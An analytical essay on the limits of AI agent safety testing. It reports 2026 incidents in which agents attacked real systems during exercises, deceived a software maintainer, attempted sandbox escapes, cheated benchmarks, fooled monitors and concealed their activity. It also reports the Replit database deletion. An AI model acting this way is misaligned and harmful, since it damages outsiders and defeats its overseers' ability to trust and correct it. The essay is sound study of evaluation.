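Operating limits reduce the loss from each failure, though not the failure rate. If the payment tool blocks any transfer above £500, a failure rate of at most 0.1% means an average loss of at most 50p per bill. A firm that pays 100 bills a month would expect to lose no more than £50 a month, which it might reasonably accept. Waiting for more certainty also has drawbacks. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that self-driving cars would cover more miles and improve faster if more people used them.

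None of this helps much with an agent that could cause a disaster. Suppose one wrong command from an agent controlling valves at a chemical plant could kill hundreds of people. No spending limit applies, and the first few failures would do too much harm for anyone to want to learn from them. If the plant's owner wanted the chance of such a command to be below one in a billion, testers would need 3 billion runs without one, in conditions just like those at the plant. The owner would do better to fit valves that cannot open dangerously whatever the agent commands, but then the evidence of safety would come from the valves rather than from tests of the agent.

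### Many rules fit the same tests

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no finite set of tests can establish which rule a model has learned, even if test runs were free. Large language models are too complex for researchers to read the rule directly, so they have to infer it from the model's outputs and the activity inside its network. But any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. If the invoice assistant has rejected every forged bill so far, its record fits the rule "reject forged bills". It fits "reject forged bills until 1 March, then pay them" equally well, and there is another such rule for every later date. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, also mentions that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date, by which time people would already be using it.

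The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record alone doesn't show what colour to expect after that date.

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, Arvan claims to have proved that we cannot know whether a model has misinterpreted its goals until it misbehaves. He says safety testing "can at best provide an illusion" that the problem is solved.

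The problem with this argument is that it applies to everything people have learned from experience. By Arvan's standard, nobody has ever shown that anything is safe. A bridge that has carried lorries for fifty years could still collapse next week, and an accountant with a spotless record could still start stealing, because past behaviour doesn't rule out either. People still cross the bridge and employ the accountant, and they are not foolish to do so.

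A weaker version of the argument still holds. Engineers can dismiss the idea that a bridge will suddenly fail next Tuesday because they know why bridges stand up, and the date doesn't affect steel. They understand much less about why a large model produces a given output, and a model's input often includes the date. Some wrong rules are also not arbitrary, because training rewards them.

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, gives two examples of systems that did well in training without learning the task. In one, a programmer reported that software he was evolving to classify images had reached a suspiciously high score within an hour. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the software had learned to sort them by how long they took to arrive. In the other, people trained a simulated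 robot hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

A similar gap can arise when developers write the rule themselves. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) imagines a powerful AI system that must ignore anyone's wish for other people to suffer. Its developers define suffering by visible signs of severe distress, such as screaming and weeping. This definition would work in many ordinary cases, but it might also lead the system to free criminals from prison and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to their room. Arvan argues that developers can only fix a strict meaning for such words, allow a set amount of flexibility, or let the system learn how flexible to be. He doubts that any of these options would reliably prevent such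 behaviour.

Testers can look for a wrong rule once they suspect it. If they think the assistant may be recognising forged bills by their file format, they can forge some in a different format and see whether it still catches them. They can't do this for a cue that nobody has thought of. This is tolerable if the assistant can pay only approved suppliers, because a wrong rule will probably show up as a modest loss that the firm can put right. If a system controls something irreplaceable, a wrong rule could go unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

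### Conditions that strangers choose

The rule of three holds only if the test runs resemble the agent's later work, much as a random sample of voters resembles the electorate. Kalra and Paddock observe that tests of simple car parts come close to meeting this condition. Engineers know the range of temperatures and impacts that a curtain air bag will face, and they can recreate them in a laboratory. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to cope with whatever is on the road, and an agent with a browser has to do the same on the internet, including with pages that people write after the tests end.

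Attackers also choose their emails deliberately. Suppose that, of all the emails someone could write to the invoice assistant, one in a billion would make it pay a thief. Random testing would almost certainly miss that email, but a thief who found it would send it to every firm that uses the assistant. A failure rate of one in a billion on random emails would then become close to 100% under attack. The hijacking attacks that American and British testers wrote for one particular model showed a milder form of this effect, working far more often than the old ones.

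Sampling also gets harder as the thing being tested gets bigger. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that people do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said that moving "from model to system to multi-agent" adds many more sources of variance to the result.

When testers put a fixed question to a model, only the answer varies. Once the model can use tools, the result of each step affects the next. As a rough illustration, if a task has five steps and each can turn out in three ways, the task can go 3⁵, or 243, ways. Two agents doing such tasks side by side have 243², or 59,049, combinations, and the number grows further if one agent's output becomes the other's input. Osogami adds that separate organisations may run the same agent without knowing of each other. The more copies there are, the more likely one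 will find a loophole and break an important constraint.

A firm can avoid much of this by closing the environment, as the approved list of payees does for the invoice assistant. The thief can still choose the words of an email, but not where the money goes. This works well for narrow agents. It works less well for an agent that people buy to research any subject or repair any program, because much of its value comes from working in an open environment. The owner can still forbid some actions, but only those that somebody has foreseen to be dangerous.

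Osogami, who works at IBM Research, proposes a different kind of limit for advanced agents, on how many actions they can take in a row without human involvement. He is concerned with catastrophes as severe as human extinction, which nobody could safely stage in a real environment. He argues that nobody can fully observe the state of an open environment, but it is possible to count an agent's actions. If experience has shown that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could allow sequences of 100 but still forbid thousands or millions.

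The proposal has the advantage that nobody needs to predict every situation the agent will meet. But it assumes that developers can identify and exclude dangerous actions beforehand, so that any single action left is harmless. This seems doubtful for an agent that could empty a bank account with one transfer, so the cap would have to come with limits on the agent's tools. The regulator would also need evidence that the shorter sequences carry very low risk. For catastrophes, that means showing that they would be very rare, and the rule of three applies again.

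### When the agent can recognise a test

An agent might behave differently when it is being tested. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is an early and plain explanation of why. Suppose developers notice that a model sometimes deceives people, so they change its training and then catch it less often. The new training may have made the model more honest, or only better at deceiving people or calculating when it would get caught. The test results would look the same either way. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators concluded that he had used performance-enhancing drugs throughout his career.

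Karnofsky also describes a "King Lear problem". Two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding who will inherit his kingdom, and show their contempt once he has given it away. An AI system with aims of its own might likewise behave well for as long as people could modify it or shut it down. People can't directly test what it would do after they lost that control. Even 3 million runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate was low while people were in control.

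A system can do this without anything like a plan. Korzekwa recounts an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to eliminate mutations that made the organisms copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones, but after a while the population sped up anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so his deletions had selected for organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly otherwise.

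When Karnofsky wrote his essay, few AI systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors, and he compared studying the problem to studying human medicine using only mice. Researchers now have more suitable models to study and have begun to measure how often models recognise tests. NPR quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

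The problem may grow as systems become more capable than the people testing them. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal. The child has no references and must rely on interviews and work trials the child designs, which the applicants understand far better than the child does.

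American regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test the cars on the road and understand the device that switched the controls on. AI testers can try to do something similar by observing agents outside test conditions and studying the mechanisms behind their behavior.

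Testers can hide tests in an agent's ordinary work instead of running them separately. A firm might slip a few harmless forged bills into the agent's inbox each week. If nothing distinguishes them from other bills, the agent can't treat them differently, so the results are evidence of what it does in use. Hidden tests help even if the agent behaves well only to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky notes that such an agent could be useful if audits were frequent and good enough to catch most deception. Hidden tests therefore work well for bills and similar routine work. They are much weaker for the worst cases, because it is hard to fake a convincing opportunity to take over a country's power grid, and it would be reckless to offer a real one.

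The other approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that interpretability can reveal deceptive reasoning that tests of behaviour miss. The paper also acknowledges that the methods are hard to scale up, that their results are uncertain, and that what a model has learned may not match human concepts. Karnofsky thinks a model might be able to arrange its internals to mislead researchers, but that this would be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively. Arvan would object that observations of a network are finite too. Even so, an engineer who knew how a model recognised forged bills could dismiss many of the rules that merely fit its test results. Where the possible harms are severe, the engineer would have to be confident of having missed nothing important, which is much harder.

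Korzekwa raises a further difficulty with the timing of tests. Regulators usually test a product after the manufacturer has built it and before the public can buy it. This makes sense for a car, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road. But a sufficiently capable AI system could do harm while its developers were still training or testing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the computers that contain it or manipulating the staff. The test would then come too late, or might itself give the system the opportunity to do harm. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for other products could be part of a good approach, especially early on. They suit an invoice assistant, which testers can try out in an imitation bank not connected to a real one. But he argues that policy for the most capable systems has to treat the danger to the public as beginning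 during development.

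## How well test results predict what agents do in use

In July 2026 a test itself did harm, as Korzekwa had warned could happen. A group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the agents did this autonomously. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked.

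Optimists and doubters disagree about how well test results predict what an agent will do later, in an office or on the open internet. The incidents of that summer are unusually good evidence because the agents acted on real people and systems, but they are an imperfect guide to ordinary use, since all of them happened during tests of hacking ability.

### What Anthropic's audits had not found

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises, and it later found a fourth, from January. An outside partner had built each exercise, which required a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents occurred over seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

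The models behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by luck.

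Anthropic had audited its models before release and had seen milder forms of the same recklessness, but it acknowledges that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that could not be solved within the permitted targets. This is a real example of the problem doubters raise about cues that nobody has thought of.

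Alignment tests did show a difference in the right direction before release, which favours the optimists, but it was too small for anyone to act on. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The version without that practice did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

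### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

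Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). However, most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models. Even if those runs were independent, by the rule of three, one could conclude only that the five models' combined rate was probably below about 7%.

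AISI had some warning from its own tests. A week earlier, it had reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, all five models in that study sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But AISI had not seen a model deceive strangers in order to cheat, and it says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what happened.

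Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the internet open and the filters off. He has a point, because a closed network would have protected the maintainer whatever the model tried to do. But AISI had also given earlier models internet access, and had judged the risk acceptable. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI thinks these faults pushed agents towards misbehaviour but don't fully explain it, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

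Capability tests seem likely to keep creating this danger, because testers give the agent every advantage. If the agent has the ability they are testing for, it also has the means and a reason to use it. AISI now plans to set finer limits on internet access and to monitor tests as they run.

### A test built from the incidents

AISI also used what it had learned to build a new test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software other people use. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the tools, the internet and the people on it, so the agent could not reach anything real. The researchers ran each scenario five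 times, again with OpenAI's filters off.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in 0%. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, such as creating a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

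The result depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the 10 scenarios where Astra had attacked most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49 (8%). Customers can therefore reduce the risk by writing careful instructions, but a test score depends on the particular instructions used as well as on the model.

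Astra also asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs of those 10 scenarios, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The software always sent Astra the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that the message was automated. A person might have refused, so the results are a better guide to how an agent behaves when it works unattended than when its owner answers its questions.

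Souly and colleagues found a serious problem before it hurt anyone. But they designed the scenarios to provoke attacks, so 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary work. They also expect that OpenAI's filters would have blocked much of this behaviour.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest recent case of a test changing what a company did, but it is weak evidence that the test predicts harm, because an unreleased model has no record in public use. Researchers can check crash test results against deaths because people go on driving the cars that did badly. If developers withhold every agent that fails a test, the public is better protected, but nobody can compare how agents that passed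 and agents that failed behave in public use.

### Different tests, different rankings

OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. In Astra's system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence is a simulation based on tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

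Both results can be right. OpenAI's simulation consisted largely of routine work, and AISI's scenarios consisted of frustrating hacking exercises. Suppose a share $q$ of a customer's tasks resembles AISI's scenarios and the rest resemble OpenAI's. If Sol faced the same number of tasks in the simulation as Astra did, Astra's overall rate of serious misbehaviour would be

$$(1-q)\times 0.00063 + q\times 0.29$$

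and Sol's would be

$$(1-q)\times 0.00135 + q\times 0.06$$

The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.003. Astra would be the safer choice for a customer if fewer than about 1 task in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios, and Sol would be safer if more did. This is only a rough illustration, because the two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour and AISI had removed the filters. But it shows that the safer choice of model can depend on how often hard or impossible tasks come up, which neither test measures.

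Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tried to recreate its incidents in simulations. In 150 runs of a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in use.

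The rankings changed again when Anthropic tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.1 never tried, although it had done severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 27% in the hacking exercise to 70% in the sandbox test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, 70% to 59%.

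A model's behaviour can vary widely between two moments that look alike. Anthropic took records of the real incidents, cut each one off just before a harmful step, and had other models choose what to do next. Opus 5 declined to proceed 100% of the time at the decisive point in Mythos 5's incident, but almost never at the decisive point in the research model's incident. A test that used only one of these records would have made Opus 5 look either very safe or very dangerous. Anthropic notes that choosing a single step after another model's work is not the same as doing the whole task.

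In a third simulation, based loosely on the Hugging Face breach, none of Anthropic's production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating during training can make such attacks more likely, which is something developers can work on.

### When an agent recognises a test, or thinks it does

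The agent may have recognised any of these simulations as a test. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The news publication Transformer reports that Astra is remarkably aware of tests, according to its system card, and might therefore be pretending to behave well. Dan Selsam was referring to this problem when he said that OpenAI is losing the ability to evaluate its models.

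The 2026 results suggest that an agent can also behave worse in a test than in use, although people usually worry about the opposite. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in its written reasoning in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. Souly and colleagues likewise think that signs of a simulation may have driven some of Astra's attacks.

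If an agent does harm only when it correctly recognises a simulation, a figure such as 82% greatly overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 also justified its actions on the real internet by saying it was in a simulation. Anthropic first explained its July incidents by saying that the models had believed they were in a simulation, then withdrew that explanation as too strong. When its researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

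Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. One possible cause is that models do much of their training in simulations, so they may be inclined to conclude that they are in one. Testers can count how often a model mentions a test, but they can't correct its score without knowing whether noticing the test made it behave better or worse, and the effect may differ between models.

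The same habit can mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the system flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. After researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the instructions, the system flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

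These incidents are fairly consistent with Alex Mallen's view that current systems do not game their tasks for some very long-term goal. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four cases, and AISI also concludes that its agents were trying to finish the exercise. This is compatible with Selsam's worry, because an agent doesn't need a long-term plan to deceive people or to behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An assistant that lies to a supplier to get today's bills paid is still a problem for the firm using it, even if it has no long-term goal.

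Evidence for Mallen's view may also become harder to collect. Much of what researchers know about agents' motives comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they act. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade the systems that monitor this reasoning, though so far mostly in tests where it had told them to try.

### Scores that depend on how testers count

Some test results are hard to interpret, whether or not they predict what agents do in use. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR produced three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and did not consider them robust.

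How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Suppose that in 100 runs of a task a model succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats to reach the answer 12 times and fails 48 times. It scores 52% if cheating counts as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and about 45% (40 out of 88) if the testers leave out the cheated runs. The task would therefore fall within the model's time horizon under the first rule and beyond it under the other two. None of the rules is obviously right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat, and for some dangerous tasks the ability to get around the rules is part of what testers want to measure.

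Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that cheating is a general problem in tests of hacking ability, because it takes the same skill that the tests measure. They cite an audit in which agents could exploit flaws in every task of some widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and so get a nearly perfect score without solving the problems. In another benchmark, which asks agents to find obscure information online, some agents recognised after a very long search that they were being tested and looked for the test's specification.

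A scoring program can also give the wrong score when the agent is trying to do the job. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a small program to look for bugs in some software. The agent's program crashes because of its own bug, and the agent reports the crash as a flaw in the software. A scorer that checks only whether something crashed would wrongly give the agent credit.

Tests of security also go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers spent over a decade testing intrusion detection systems on datasets from the early 1990s that had become obsolete within two years. Agents' scores on an old test can also rise because their training data includes published solutions. They suggest that testers hide random markers where an agent doing the task as intended has no reason to look, and reject any score where a marker appears in the output. Testers could also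 pay for an agent to attack the benchmark itself, and treat the benchmark as reasonably secure if the attacker fails after spending, say, $10,000. This would not guarantee that a score is genuine, but a buyer would know how much effort had gone into checking.

### Asking an agent is not the same as watching it

Questionnaires avoid much of the danger of testing agents, because a model that only answers questions can't attack anything. In one question from TrustLLM, a well-known set of tests, the model is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Almost any model can pick the right answer, and doing so seems to reveal little about how an agent would act if it controlled a bank account.

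*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* explains why test results differ from what agents do in use. In one of its examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email announcing a new version. It would have to work out that the email concerned it and that copying was possible. It could also use a whole computer rather than only answer yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next.

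Anyone who infers safety from a model's answers about imaginary situations assumes that the answers also hold for the model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour in a few situations carries over to the rest. The paper describes its evidence against the first assumption as preliminary and the question as still open. In Anthropic's investigation, researchers asked an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, partway through the record of its incident, whether it had permission to access the systems it was attacking. It said yes every time and never identified the systems as belonging to unrelated third parties, although they did. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. If these models can't reliably describe what they have just done, their predictions about imaginary situations deserve even less trust.

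Even a test that measures a model's behaviour may stop too early. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss what happens as a conversation develops. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

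The paper also warns that a high refusal rate can hide other bad behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but someone in distress may need a kind reply and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants tests to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. For the invoice assistant, this would mean counting the genuine bills it failed to pay.

Cisco (2026), which has an interest in the subject because it sells security products, measured how often attackers could get a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. They succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every model in the study. Settings also made a large difference. Switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut their success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. The study tested conversations rather than agents at work, but it shows that buyers may learn little from a single-prompt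 score if they don't know how the testers set up the model.

### Counting incidents without knowing how many tasks went well

The best check on all these tests would be a record of what agents do after release. *The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), is an attempt to build one. It draws on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merges 602 candidate reports into 487 records covering 2022 to 2026. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The registry separates cases of real damage, like the Replit deletion, from demonstrations that damage was possible.

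In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. That share depends mostly on who reports what, and Kumar and colleagues reject reading it as the chance that an agent's failure hurts somebody or as the risk of using an agent. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and accidental failures involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. If security researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the share would fall without agents becoming any safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share from 24% to 40%.

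In the registry, 54% of records of fully autonomous agents show real harm, against 8% for assistants. These percentages don't show how much more dangerous autonomy makes agents, because the two groups of records came to light in different ways and nobody knows how many tasks either kind of agent performed. An agent with 10 incidents in a million tasks is much more dangerous than one with 10 in a billion, but the registry would list 10 records for each.

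The incident rate in Anthropic's own records depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found its first three incidents by examining about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access, or one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents altogether, or one for every 120 million. Neither rate measures the risk to a customer, and the second is over 2,000 times lower mainly because it includes a huge amount of activity in which this kind of incident could hardly have happened.

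The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 hijacking cases, all of which involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures in which nobody was attacking the agent, and 87 of them did real harm. An agent with an excellent hijacking score could still cause an accident like the Replit deletion.

To find out whether a test predicts harm, developers would have to publish the scores before release, along with the scaffold, instructions and permissions used in the test. Companies that deploy the agents would have to count both tasks and incidents, using the same definition of harm as the test. Developers already do some of the necessary monitoring internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model's most concerning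 behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review intended to catch such problems.

For common failures, the number of tasks to review is manageable. Suppose Astra and Sol misbehaved in real work as often as they did in OpenAI's simulation, about once in 1,600 tasks and once in 740, respectively. Reviewing roughly 30,000 tasks from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison would have to cover perhaps a dozen models, including some with poor scores, because a worthless test would still put two models in the right order half the time. Reviewers would also have to check tasks that set off no alarm, since a count based only on alarms would miss agents like Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong.

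## The case that companies gain too little from safety tests

Comparing a dozen agents in real work would require reviewing about 360,000 tasks. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 60,000 hours, or more than 30 years of work for one person. Every company that sells or uses agents would benefit from the results, but probably none would benefit enough to justify paying for the reviews by itself.

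In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that AI companies face this difficulty with safety work in general. They say AI companies have the same reasons as other companies to make their products safe, but that those reasons appear to be weaker. Their argument does not depend on managers being indifferent to harm. They often treat companies as caring only about profit to examine a bad case, but they find this implausible and warn that assuming it may help make it true.

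The case against relying on companies to test their agents for safety is that harm often falls on outsiders, buyers cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, rivals benefit from a good test without paying for it, testing delays sales, and opponents can use a bad result against the company that recorded it.

### Harm that falls on other people

When the invoice assistant pays a thief, the customer loses money and the company that built the assistant may lose the customer. But an agent could also attack the computers of someone who was never a customer. Economists call a harm that falls on people other than those who caused it an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

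A company can lose money on tests that benefit society if it would bear only part of the harm they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a test programme costs $20 million, including sales lost to delay, and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm by 5 percentage points. On average it prevents 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million, of harm, so society gains $30 million. But if the company would bear only 20% of the harm, through lost customers, fines and compensation, the programme saves it an average of only $10 million, so it does not test.

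In general, a company that considers only its own costs will test when

$$s \times \Delta p \times H > C$$

where $s$ is the share of the harm it bears, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of harm, $H$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is the cost of testing. The break-even share here is 20/50, or 40%.

A small company may be unable to pay that share, whatever a court orders. A company worth $300 million can lose at most $300 million, or 30% of the harm. Askell and colleagues note that such a limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

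The example also assumes that the programme cuts the chance of harm by 5 percentage points, and nobody knows the actual figure for any test of an agent. If the cut were only 1 point, the programme would prevent $10 million of harm on average, and the company would be right to skip it even if it bore the whole cost of an accident. Someone who believes that tests reveal very little about agents therefore has less reason to complain that companies do too little testing.

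### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

The company in the example would still test if customers paid it over $10 million more for a safer agent. But customers have little reason to pay more if they can't tell which agents are safer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this problem in the market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon, meaning it has hidden faults, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer even less.

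In another invented example, a firm would pay $1,000 a month for a safe assistant and $600 for an unsafe one. Half the assistants on the market are safe, but the firm can't tell which, so it will pay at most $800 for any of them. A safe assistant costs its maker $850 a month, including testing, and an unsafe one costs $500. The maker of a safe assistant therefore loses at least $50 a month on each sale, so it stops testing or leaves the market. No one sells the firm an assistant it knows to be safe, even though it would pay more than $850 a month for one.

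In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson applied economics of this kind to computer security. He argued that insecurity was "at least as much due to perverse incentives", contrary to a common view that better technical tools would solve the problem. The causes he listed included externalities and the gap between what buyers and sellers know.

Agents can be harder to judge than used cars. A driver will probably discover a bad gearbox within months, but a firm could use an assistant for years before a forged bill gets past it. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which agents cause accidents leaves buyers and the public exposed in the meantime. Waiting would be particularly bad when failures can't be undone.

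Economists also know that the problem can disappear when sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are. The maker of the safest assistant then has reason to publish its results. Buyers assume that the silent companies have something worse to offer, which gives the maker of the next safest a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst company stays silent. An accepted test could start this process for agents. At present, though, a company can choose a benchmark, a scaffold and settings that suit its product, and tests from OpenAI and the UK institute have ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Buyers therefore learn little from a good score or from the lack of one.

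### Tests that help rivals

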